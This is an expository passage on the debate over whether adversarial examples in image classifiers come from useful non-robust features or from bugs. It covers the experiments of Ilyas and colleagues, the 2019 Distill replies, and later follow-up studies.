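The average is the most useful feature of the three and also the most dangerous to rely on.

In this framework, a classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of its features. The last layer of a deep network does essentially this with the values from the layer before it. Ordinary training weights features only by how useful they are, whereas adversarial training weights them by how useful they remain after an attack.

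### Training on wrong labels

The definitions don't show that photographs contain such features. To find out, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, and used it to build a new training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. For each training image, they chose a target class.
2. They used PGD to alter the image slightly until the network assigned it to the target class.
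3. They stored the altered image with the target class as its label.
4. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, which typically changes a pixel's brightness by about two steps out of 255. A person looking through the new training set would see clear photographs of dogs with labels such as "ship" or "frog".

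They chose the target class in two ways. In the random version, each image got a class drawn at random. In the fixed version, every image moved to the next class on the list, so all the dogs became "frog" and all the frogs became "horse". The new networks had the following accuracy on ordinary test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
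| perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| perturbed images, fixed labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the lecture, Mądry uses a simpler case with only dogs and cats, where every training image of a dog is labeled "cat" and every cat is labeled "dog". A network that learned from the visible animals would get nearly every test image wrong, but the network in his example got 78% right.

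The 64.4% result on Restricted ImageNet is stronger than a comparison with guessing suggests. Always answering "dog" would score about 58%, because 118 of the dataset's 203 original ImageNet classes are dog breeds. But a network couldn't have learned to do this from the fixed-label set, where the dog pictures had a different label.

The CIFAR-10 result also holds on CIFAR-10.1, a separate collection of similar photographs. The network trained on fixed labels scored 44% there, and the one trained on random labels scored 55%.

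### The visible rule and the faint rule

The fixed-label version is the harder test because two different rules fit its training set. A network could learn to answer "frog" for any image of a dog, or for any image that contains the faint pattern the attack added. On an unaltered photograph of a dog, the first rule gives "frog", while the second gives "dog" if real dog photographs contain the faint pattern that the attack uses to imitate a dog.

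The network classified 43.7% of the test images as their true class and 16.2% as the next class on the list. It had partly learned both rules but relied more on the faint one.

Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the experiment, this time attacking an adversarially trained network. Such a network should make little use of fragile patterns, so the perturbations against it should contain few of them. The new network gave the true class for only 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. With little to learn from the perturbations, it learned the visible rule. This control shows that the earlier result came from the perturbations and not from a general ability of networks to recover from wrong labels.

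With random labels, the same control gave 25.2%, well above guessing. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to comments on the paper, explains how this can happen. In its example, a robust feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but the attack pushes it 0.1 toward the assigned label, and a network can learn from that shift. If dogs and cats swap labels instead, the attack only changes the correlation from $-1$ to $-0.9$, so the feature still points to the wrong class.

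Some of the 63.3% could therefore come from robust features. The 43.7% is lower, but it is much better evidence for non-robust ones.

### Removing the fragile features

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the labels and changed the images to make a training set in which only robust features predict the label. Nobody can list those features, so they used the ones an adversarially trained network had learned.

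Let $g(x)$ be the list of values in the last layer before the network's output. For each training image $x$, they picked an unrelated training image as a starting point and changed it by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The robust network represents the result $x_r$ the same way as $x$, and $x_r$ keeps the label of $x$. Everything in $x_r$ that the robust network ignores comes from the starting image, whose class is unrelated to that label, so the fragile patterns are still present but no longer predict the label.

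They called this the "robustified" data set and trained a new network on it without any adversarial examples. As a control, they built another data set in the same way from the features of an ordinary network. These are the results on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and on test images under attack, with the budget in the $\ell_2$ norm:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 0.25 | Robust accuracy, 0.5 |
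|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| ordinary, images from an ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Mądry tells students that this result refutes any claim that a standard part of training, such as stochastic gradient descent or the ResNet design, is enough by itself to make a model vulnerable. He is right, because the same methods produced a much more robust network from different data. The result also makes it unlikely that ordinary networks are vulnerable only because they fit accidental patterns in their training images. The robustified images contain many such patterns, left over from the starting images, and the network trained on them was still fairly robust.

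His summary, "it really is about features", is stronger than the results support. At a budget of 0.5, the new network had less than a third of the robust accuracy of the network that supplied its features. Part of the loss is ordinary overfitting. At 0.25, a network trained the same way had a robust accuracy of 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on new robustified images and 48.27% on ordinary photographs. The drop between the last two occurs because robustified images differ slightly from photographs. The rest of the shortfall could come from fragile features that survived the procedure, or from something in the training method.

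The control images mostly look like the starting photographs, so their labels seem arbitrary to a person, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly. This figure isn't comparable with the 43.7% from the relabelling experiment, because no perturbation budget limited the changes to the control images.

### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a simple case in full. The inputs of the two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier is

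$$\mathrm{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu\big)$$

The natural way to measure a change $\delta$ relative to the data is the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$, which counts standard deviations. The attacker's budget instead limits the Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2$. The two measures can rank changes differently when the data vary much more in some directions than in others.

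Suppose each input has two measurements, with means of 2 and 0.2 for the positive class and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The measurements are equally informative, since both means are two standard deviations from zero. But a step of length 0.5 is half a standard deviation along the first measurement and five standard deviations along the second. The most accurate classifier gives the second measurement ten times the weight of the first, which an attacker can exploit by shifting the second measurement.

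Robust training in this model learns the correct means but the wrong covariance matrix. For small budgets, Ilyas and colleagues proved that it learns

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12 \Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda \Sigma + \tfrac14 \Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. At $1/\lambda = 0$ this is just $\Sigma$. As $1/\lambda$ increases, the learned variances become more equal, which brings the classifier's idea of distance closer to the attacker's. With $1/\lambda = 0.25$, for example, it treats the two variances as 1.46 and 0.31, when they are really 1 and 0.01. The table compares three classifiers under an attack of length 0.5:

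| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| most accurate | 99.8% | 23.4% |
| first measurement only | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| learned covariance with $1/\lambda = 0.25$ | 98.2% | 93.8% |

The most accurate classifier has the kind of tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described. Its most sensitive direction is 79 degrees from the line between the two means, compared with 20 degrees for the robustly trained classifier. Removing the tilt lowers accuracy even with unlimited data, so overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin gave as the cause, does not explain it here.

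Stutz and colleagues' objection to the weak clues also applies here. A step of five standard deviations along the second measurement turns a typical positive input into one that is more likely negative than positive. It counts as an attack only because someone chose plain length as the measure of a small change. Mądry accepts this and uses it in his argument, telling students that adversarial examples are "a human phenomenon".

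### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, models share adversarial examples because they learn the same weak clues. If photographs contain such clues, the same reasoning explains why adversarial examples transfer between real networks, including those trained on different images, and why two networks so often choose the same wrong label. A perturbation that contains real evidence for "frog" should push any network that uses that evidence towards "frog".

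Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network architectures. They trained each on the fixed-label images made with the ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They separately trained each architecture on the original data and measured how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from its perturbations. The pattern held when the researchers counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong label.

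Five architectures is a small sample, and some may be better at learning from any data. But the account made a prediction that could have turned out wrong, and neither the linearity hypothesis nor the theorems about high-dimensional space would have led researchers to try the experiment.

### From some perturbations to all of them

The relabelling experiment rules out the view that adversarial perturbations are always meaningless. Engstrom and colleagues describe a hypothetical network giving a large weight to a feature that is useless on real photographs. An attacker could fool this network by changing the feature, and a second network could learn the feature from the relabelled images, but the second network would then do no better than guessing on the ordinary test set. Meaningless perturbations therefore can't explain the experiment's accuracy of 43.7%.

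The definitions also let a feature count as useful and non-robust when nothing fragile in it predicts the label. Such a feature can be the sum of a robust, useful part and a fragile, useless part. The sum is useful, but an attacker can reverse it by changing only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions allow this case, but reply that their experiment excludes it, because a network that learned from changes to the useless part would not have done well on ordinary images.

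The evidence still shows that some perturbations made by attacking ordinary networks change patterns that help to classify new photographs. It doesn't show what share of a network's vulnerability comes from those patterns. A single perturbation could contain both real evidence for another class and meaningless changes that happen to affect one network.

Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote that their findings "do not preclude" other causes, and they kept that caveat in the version published at NeurIPS. As an example they cite Nakkiran (2019), who built adversarial examples that don't transfer and don't teach a new network anything. Engstrom and colleagues do not rule out that adversarial examples can be bugs. They also do not claim that the data are the only cause, since a fragile feature matters only if a network learns it, and some architectures might not learn it.

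Mądry's takeaway slide has neither caveat. A student who learns that adversarial examples "arise from" non-robust features would reasonably think that this is the whole explanation. The paper's abstract contributes to this impression by saying that they can be "directly attributed" to such features. In an MIT tutorial the following year, *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, Santurkar (2020) said more cautiously that the brittleness can be "largely attributed" to models solving tasks differently from people. Even "largely" is an estimate, because the 2019 experiments didn't measure how much of the brittleness this difference explains.

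The paper also dismisses competing explanations rather quickly. It argues that linearity can't be the full explanation, because some adversarial examples violate it and less linear classifiers are no more robust. It rejects high dimension as the full explanation because people have trained reasonably robust networks. Both objections are fair against anything offered as a complete explanation, but the features account needs some of the same mathematics. Many weak patterns add up to a strong feature for the same reason that many tiny changes add up to a large shift in a linear score, and the effect grows with the number of inputs.

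### The price of ignoring useful features

In the 2018 tutorial, Mądry said that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness "can exist". In the later slides, he said that a robust model can use only robust features and so "will get a lower standard accuracy". He also expected it to need more data because it has to ignore part of the information in each image.

The stronger claim doesn't follow from the experiments. Giving up a predictive feature lowers accuracy only if the remaining features can't make up for it. The relabelling experiment shows that fragile features are enough to classify many photographs correctly, but not that they add anything to the robust features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a data set on which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training produces one that ignores a predictive feature and is still perfectly accurate and perfectly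 robust.

Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lowered the accuracy of their own networks from 95.25% to 90.83%. But the robust network in Bunzel's comparison that showed no clear loss at this budget is also as accurate as their ordinary network, so features that survive the attack are enough for that level of accuracy. It is still unknown whether these features are also enough to match today's best ordinary models.

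When fragile features contain information that no other feature provides, the accuracy lost by ignoring them depends on the size of the changes the classifier must resist. In the example with two measurements, an attack of length 0.5 reverses the second measurement, so a robust classifier has to mostly ignore that measurement. If attacks are limited to length 0.05, the same measurement is a robust feature, and the most accurate classifier already has a robust accuracy of 99.3%. Tsipras and colleagues also found this in CIFAR-10, where adversarial training on the same photographs reduced standard accuracy more when larger attacks were allowed.

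## The 2019 Distill discussion: features, bugs or both

In August 2019, three months after the features paper appeared, the online journal Distill published six comments on it with replies from the MIT authors. All twelve participants signed the introduction to the exchange, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). The editors, Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert, invited some researchers who were already testing the results and others who knew the subject well.

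The editors worried about replication because anyone who studies adversarial examples has to act as both attacker and defender, and can easily use a weak attack by accident. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each rebuilt the relabelling experiment independently and found the same effect. Nobody reported a failed replication, so the argument was mostly about what the results meant.

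In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) describes a bug as an aberration in the classifier rather than an intrinsic property of the data. In this debate, a feature is a pattern in the data that helps classify new images. Better training might eventually remove all adversarial examples if they were all bugs, but if some come from features, a network with no bugs could still be easy to attack.

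### What the second network learned

In the relabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each photograph towards another class, labelled it as that class, and found that a new network trained on these photographs did well on ordinary ones. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the new network could have learned from robust features after all, since a small perturbation might make a dog's ears very slightly more catlike.

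Even such a faint trace can teach a network an accurate rule. In the authors' example of a robust feature that is positive for cats and negative for dogs, shifting the feature by 0.1 towards a random label is enough for a network to learn which sign means "cat". That rule gets only half of the training labels right, but it is always right on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

To measure the leakage, Goh took a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10 and used the ten weighted sums of pixels it computes, one for each class, as his robust features. Because these features are linear, he could calculate exactly how an attack of Euclidean length 0.25 can change them, and for at least 80% of test images no such attack changes the classifier's prediction. He then trained a new linear classifier on only these ten numbers from each relabelled image and tested it on ordinary photographs. It scored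 23.5% after training on the random-label set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-label set.

Goh writes that robust features can explain at least 23.5% "out of 88%" of the accuracy on the random-label set. Both figures are test accuracies, so 23.5% isn't the share of the effect that robust features explain. The 88% also seems to come from the wrong data set. Goh used CIFAR-10, for which Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3%, while their figure for Restricted ImageNet is 87.9%. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10%, so Goh's ten features account for 13.5 of the 53.3 points above guessing, or about a quarter.

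That quarter is only a rough guide. More could have leaked, because a deep network can compute robust features that no weighted sum of pixels captures. But Goh's test measures what a learner could get from the robust features, and the network in the original experiment may not have used them.

With fixed labels, the robust features still point to the wrong class after the attack, so a classifier that relies on them does worse than guessing (6.81% accuracy). Engstrom and colleagues reply that leakage was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-label set. Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on that set.

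Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, asked whether the experiment needed perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 for only two passes through CIFAR-10, to a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then ran it on the 50,000 training images, kept the 18,768 it misclassified, and labeled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabeled images still classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

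The mistakes of a half-trained network help explain this. In an example from the authors' reply, the network associates green backgrounds with frogs, so it labels a horse on a green background "frog". A second network trained on such mistakes learns the same association, which helps it classify real frogs because many frog pictures have green backgrounds.

Wallace calls this a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them. In his most extreme example, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned a digit to every picture in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. A new network trained only on the clothing images and these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. When Wallace rescaled the clothing images using the digits' mean and variance, the figure rose to 94.5%.

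Wallace also tried a version of the relabelling experiment on 32 random points in a square, each with a random label. A network fitted all 32, and a second network trained only on the first one's adversarial examples recovered 23 of the original labels. No feature of the points could have predicted random labels, so the second network must have copied part of the first one's decision boundary. This seems to be only weak evidence against the features account, because Wallace scored the second network on points that the first had memorised, while Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on new photographs. On new points with random labels, neither of Wallace's networks could do better than chance.

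Wallace's experiments show that success after training on wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence of invisible features. They also highlight the role of the first network, which had learned from correctly labelled images and passed on some of what it learned. But they don't refute the fixed-label result. His wrong labels matched something in each picture, often something a person could see too. In the fixed-label set, every dog was labelled "frog" whatever it looked like, so only the perturbation could connect the picture with real frogs.

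Engstrom and colleagues accept the word "distillation". Their experiment also works when the second network has a different architecture, so that network must be learning the same features as the first rather than copying its weights. They say this is their hypothesis.

Nakkiran pointed out a practical danger in the original result. If someone perturbs every training image towards the next class but keeps the correct labels, a network could learn to attach the label "dog" to the faint pattern of a frog. Class names are arbitrary, so the outcome should mirror the fixed-label experiment. By the original figures, the network would give 43.7% of test images the label of the preceding class, such as "bird" for a cat or "deer" for a dog. Nakkiran derived this by symmetry and reported no separate experiment.

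### What fragile features look like

The relabelling experiment is evidence that useful, fragile features exist, but it doesn't reveal what they are. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for them among weighted sums of pixels. Let the weights be $a$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$ over the images, which have an average of zero. The feature is $f(x) = a \cdot x / s$, and under an $\ell_2$ budget its worst-case correlation with the label is

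$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{s}$$

The first term on the right is the feature's usefulness and the second is its fragility. If images vary little along $a$, then $s$ is small and a short step covers many standard deviations.

Goh plotted usefulness against robustness for the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, using principal components as features. The fine-grained, high-frequency patterns were more fragile but also less useful. Features that were both useful and fragile seemed "conspicuously absent", so he built some by combining principal components.

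One construction adds up many fragile features, each with the sign that agrees with the label. Each feature is nearly useless alone, but the sum is useful, as with the weak clues of Tsipras and colleagues. The other construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, and the discussion calls the result "contaminated". Some made-up numbers show how similar the two can look, assuming that the component features are uncorrelated and lie in perpendicular directions.

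| Feature | Correlation with the label | Worst case under attack |
|---|---|---|
| robust and useful | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| fragile and useless | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| equal mixture of these two | 0.57 | −0.85 |
| one weak, fragile feature | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| sum of 100 such features, rescaled | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The last column is an average of $y\,f(x+\delta)$, so an attack can push it below $-1$. Both the mixture and the sum are useful, non-robust features by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, even though the fragile part of the mixture does not help predict the label.

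Goh considers this a flaw in the definition. He was surprised that the fixed-label experiment distinguishes two cases that the definition does not. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the field needed a more precise definition. Li, Wang and colleagues later challenged the theory itself in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*.

Justin Gilmer, the first author of the two-spheres study, and Dan Hendrycks thought the features claim was a special case of something researchers already knew. Models pick up superficial patterns that predict the label in their training data, and they fail when those patterns change. Fog or a different camera can cause such a change, and an adversarial attack is the worst case.

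They cited an experiment on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only the high frequencies. The pictures look plain grey to people, yet networks trained and tested on them chose the right class out of 1,000 half the time. This is valuable support for the features account because it involves no attack, no wrong labels and no first network that could pass on what it had learned. The experiment doesn't show that networks trained on ordinary photographs depend on those frequencies, or that a small perturbation could reverse them.

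Gilmer and Hendrycks also objected to calling adversarially trained models "robust". These models resist high-frequency perturbations better but can do worse on low-frequency ones. For example, adversarial training reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Gilmer and Hendrycks wanted researchers to test models on many kinds of change instead of concentrating on small gradient-based perturbations.

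Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study more kinds of changes to inputs. They disagreed that their explanation was already accepted, since most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would not have. If the sensitivity comes from useful features, a model that predicts labels better may still have it.

Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, examined the same features through neural style transfer, in which a program repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. The program adjusts an image until a classifier's internal values match the photograph's content and the painting's style. This works well with a family of networks called VGG and poorly with ResNets. Nakano noticed that VGG had also learned least from the ResNet-50's perturbations in the study by Ilyas and colleagues. If VGG makes less use of fragile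 features, the patterns it matches should make more sense to people.

He replaced the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 with those of an adversarially trained one and changed nothing else in the program. The pictures were much better, close to VGG's but somewhat noisier. He picked the best output for each network by hand and compared them by eye.

The experiment didn't explain VGG's advantage. Earlier studies had found VGG only slightly more robust than ResNets, and AlexNet, an older network with a poor reputation for style transfer, more robust than VGG. Engstrom and colleagues found that AlexNet does work if the program uses its early layers. They then measured how fragile each layer $f$ is:

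$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{x'} \|f(x') - f(x)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2\big]}$$

The numerator is the largest change a small perturbation of an image can cause in the layer's output. The denominator is the typical difference between the outputs for two images, so a low $R$ means a robust layer. The early layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. When the program took the style from a single layer, the more robust layers worked better.

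Robustness may not fully explain why ResNets do poorly at style transfer. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (2021) attributes the problem to their residual connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, because these connections produce feature maps with low entropy. Nakano's pictures suggest that robust networks use patterns closer to the ones people see, but the pictures are only indirect evidence about what causes adversarial examples.

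### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran accepted that ordinary attacks change real features. For example, when PGD alters a picture of a dog so that the network classifies it as a plane, it may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. But PGD may also exploit quirks of that one network, and Nakkiran tried to build an attack that used only those quirks.

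He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, $f$, and ten more, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting weights. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and target class $t$, his attack looks for a perturbation within the budget that minimises

$$L(f,\, x+\delta,\, t) \;+\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The first term is low when $f$ gives the target class, and the second is low when the other ten networks still give the correct label. As in PGD, each step follows the gradient and then projects the perturbation back within the budget. Nakkiran used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, which is five times the $\ell_2$ budget that Ilyas and colleagues used.

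He then tested whether the perturbations transferred to a newly trained network outside the group of ten. He also used them to repeat the fixed-label experiment, training a network on the perturbed images with each label moved to the next class. As before, a network that learned from the perturbations would give the true class on ordinary test images, while one that learned the visible rule would give the next class.

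| Attack | Success on $f$ | Success on a new network | After training on the attacked images: true class | After training on the attacked images: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

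His attack almost always works on $f$ but almost never on new networks. If his perturbations contained real evidence for the target class, the attack should also work on other networks trained on the same photographs, and a network trained on the perturbed images should be able to learn that evidence. Neither happened, so the mistake must come from something peculiar to $f$, which makes it a bug. Such bugs are common, since the $\ell_\infty$ attack found one for 98.6% of the images.

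Besides keeping the target's features out, the second term in his loss favors any change that makes the other ten networks more confident in the correct label, so a perturbed image of a dog may contain extra evidence for "dog". That could help explain why the network trained on these images learned the visible rule so thoroughly. The extra evidence doesn't weaken the case for a bug, because $f$ gives the wrong answer despite it.

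The rows for ordinary PGD slightly complicate Engstrom and colleagues' argument. In their own fixed-label experiment, the network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the next class for 16.2%, which they cite as evidence that PGD adds more than a slight trace of non-robust features. In Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ replication, the preference was reversed, with 23.7% for the true class and 40.4% for the next. The 23.7% is still evidence of the effect, because a network that followed only the visible rule would almost never give the true class. But how strongly a network prefers non-robust features evidently depends on the details of the experiment.

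Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the new attack because it supported their argument that perturbations transfer because networks share useful features. The new perturbations lacked such features and didn't transfer. When Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's data set to their plot of transfer against learning for five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

It also helped them answer Wallace. The labels on Nakkiran's images agree almost perfectly with the outputs of $f$, yet a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary photographs as $f$ does. So labels that match the first network's outputs can't alone explain the second network's success in the original experiment, and the perturbations must contain something useful.

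Nakkiran's other experiment produces bugs from data in which, he argues, no direction is fragile. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is all white or all black, with a little noise in each pixel. One label in ten is wrong. On a scale where white is $+1$ and black is $-1$, the noise changes a pixel by at most 0.1, so a classifier that uses the average brightness resists any perturbation smaller than 0.9 per pixel.

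He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 per pixel then changed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

Early in training, the network learns the simple rule about brightness. But about 1,000 of the images are mislabelled and differ from correctly labelled images of the same colour only in their pixel noise. To fit them, the network has to change its answer over very short distances, which makes its output steep. An attacker can exploit this steepness near other images too. Tanay and Griffin had found something similar with a linear classifier, which became fragile when they made it fit every noisy training image.

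The squares show that overfitting can create adversarial examples even without useful, fragile patterns in the data, but not how much overfitting contributes to the vulnerability of networks trained on photographs.

Whether the squares have non-robust features depends on the definition, and Nakkiran rejects the one in the features paper as "vacuous". For any robust feature, such as average brightness, there is another function that has the same value on every image the data can contain but changes abruptly just outside those images. By the paper's definition, that function is a useful, non-robust feature, so every data set has some. Goh's mixtures expose a related weakness in the definition. In both cases, a feature counts as non-robust even though nothing fragile in the data predicts the label.

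### What the authors conceded

Engstrom and colleagues conceded that adversarial examples can be bugs and that the data aren't the only cause. They also accepted that robust features can leak into the random-label set and that their definition allows contaminated features. The introduction to the revised paper still calls adversarial vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise well, but the experiments support only the weaker claim in the reply, that vulnerability "can arise" from such features.

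They maintained that fixing bugs won't be enough. If a network relies on a useful pattern that a small perturbation can reverse, an attacker can exploit it even if the network has no other faults. Nakkiran didn't dispute this, and wrote that "we are in both" the world of bugs and the world of features. Both sides therefore accepted that relying on non-robust features is sufficient but not necessary for a network to be vulnerable.

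Nakkiran's figures suggest that there is no simple answer to what share of adversarial examples are bugs. At the same $\ell_\infty$ budget, ordinary PGD succeeded on 99.6% of images and his bug-only attack on 98.6%. So nearly every image was open to an attack that used no features of the target class, and many were probably also open to one that did. Removing only one of these weaknesses could leave most of those images vulnerable.

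### Which repairs cost accuracy

Removing a bug doesn't necessarily lower standard accuracy, and may raise it. In the example of the black and white squares, the robust brightness rule is also the most accurate rule possible. With the made-up numbers for Goh's constructions, removing the useless part of the mixture raises the feature's correlation with the label from 0.57 to 0.80 and also makes the feature robust.

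A model that stops using the sum of 100 weak features may become less accurate, because that sum predicts the label. The Distill comments didn't measure how much accuracy such features add beyond the robust ones in photographs.

Adversarial training discourages both bugs and fragile features, so the resulting drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy doesn't measure the value of the features alone. A more direct test would be to train a network only against perturbations like Nakkiran's, which exploit its bugs, and check whether standard accuracy falls. None of the six comments includes that experiment.

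## Later tests of the features claim

The 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues all used supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict labels. In 2023, Li and colleagues asked whether fragile patterns also help networks that learn in other ways. They reasoned that the patterns should be useful for more than one kind of training if they are real features of photographs.

### Four ways of training

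They compared supervised learning with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same picture alike and different pictures differently. Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to a picture.

The researchers made their training images with the method used for the 2019 "robustified" set. This method changes an unrelated photograph until a network represents it like a target photograph, then gives it the target's label. For the non-robust set, they used an ordinary supervised network and limited the change to a Euclidean length of 0.5. For the robust set, they used an adversarially trained network and did not limit the change.

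After training a network on one of these sets, they froze it, trained a linear classifier on its internal values, and tested the classifier on ordinary photographs. Their score is its accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method achieves after training on ordinary photographs. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Data and method | Score, robust set | Score, non-robust set |
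|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| CIFAR-10, lowest of the four methods | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful only for the kind of training that produced them. Their contrastive network was 78.5% accurate after ordinary training, so its score of 0.433, a fraction of that figure, means an accuracy of about 34%, well above guessing.

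The comparison also puts the methods without labels at a disadvantage. In the non-robust set, the visible picture is unrelated to the label, and only the faint pattern predicts it. A contrastive network learns its representation without labels, so its training doesn't favor the faint pattern over the picture. Its low score therefore doesn't show that the pattern fails to predict labels.

A second experiment partly answers this objection. They made new non-robust images from networks trained without labels, starting from random noise, so there was no visible picture to distract the learner. These are the accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images:

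| Source of the patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

The supervised network had labels, and no other picture competed with the patterns, yet it learned little from them. A contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy using the same patterns, so the patterns depend on the training method.

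Transfer also depends on the training method. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Transfer between training methods is still possible, though. An attack that raised the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simpler attack that pushed an image's internal representation away from the original lowered accuracy to 33.2%.

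These findings narrow the 2019 claim without refuting it. They rule out the simple picture in which the data alone determine the fragile patterns and every learner finds the same ones. But Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, which doesn't depend on how a diffusion model would use the patterns. Nobody planted anything in the ordinary test photographs, which limits Li and colleagues' comparison of the patterns to a backdoor, a meaningless marker that someone plants in training images to trigger a chosen label.

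They also retested the "robustified" images, which had made a network fairly robust without adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, a supervised network trained on such images had a robust accuracy of about 19% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, and about 12% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. They call this a "false sense of robustness". But the first figure is close to the 21.85% in the original paper, and the second comes from a larger attack, whose perturbations can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 0.87. The results for other kinds of training are more damaging to the original claim, because they indicate that robustified data don't make a model robust under every training method. On a robust set made from a different network, a model trained by contrastive learning had a robust accuracy of only 0.2% at 4/255, and one trained by masked image modelling had 2.7%.

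### Why a network can learn from wrong labels

The relabelling experiment had no mathematical explanation until Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a version of it for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They relied on an earlier theorem about training images that are nearly perpendicular to one another, when each image is treated as a list of numbers. After long enough training on such images, the network makes the same decisions as a linear classifier whose weights are

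$$\sum_n \lambda_n\, y_n\, x_n$$

where $y_n = \pm 1$ is the label of image $x_n$ and every $\lambda_n$ is positive. An attacker who follows the gradient of this classifier adds or subtracts a multiple of the same sum. The perturbation may look like noise, but it is a blend of all the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.

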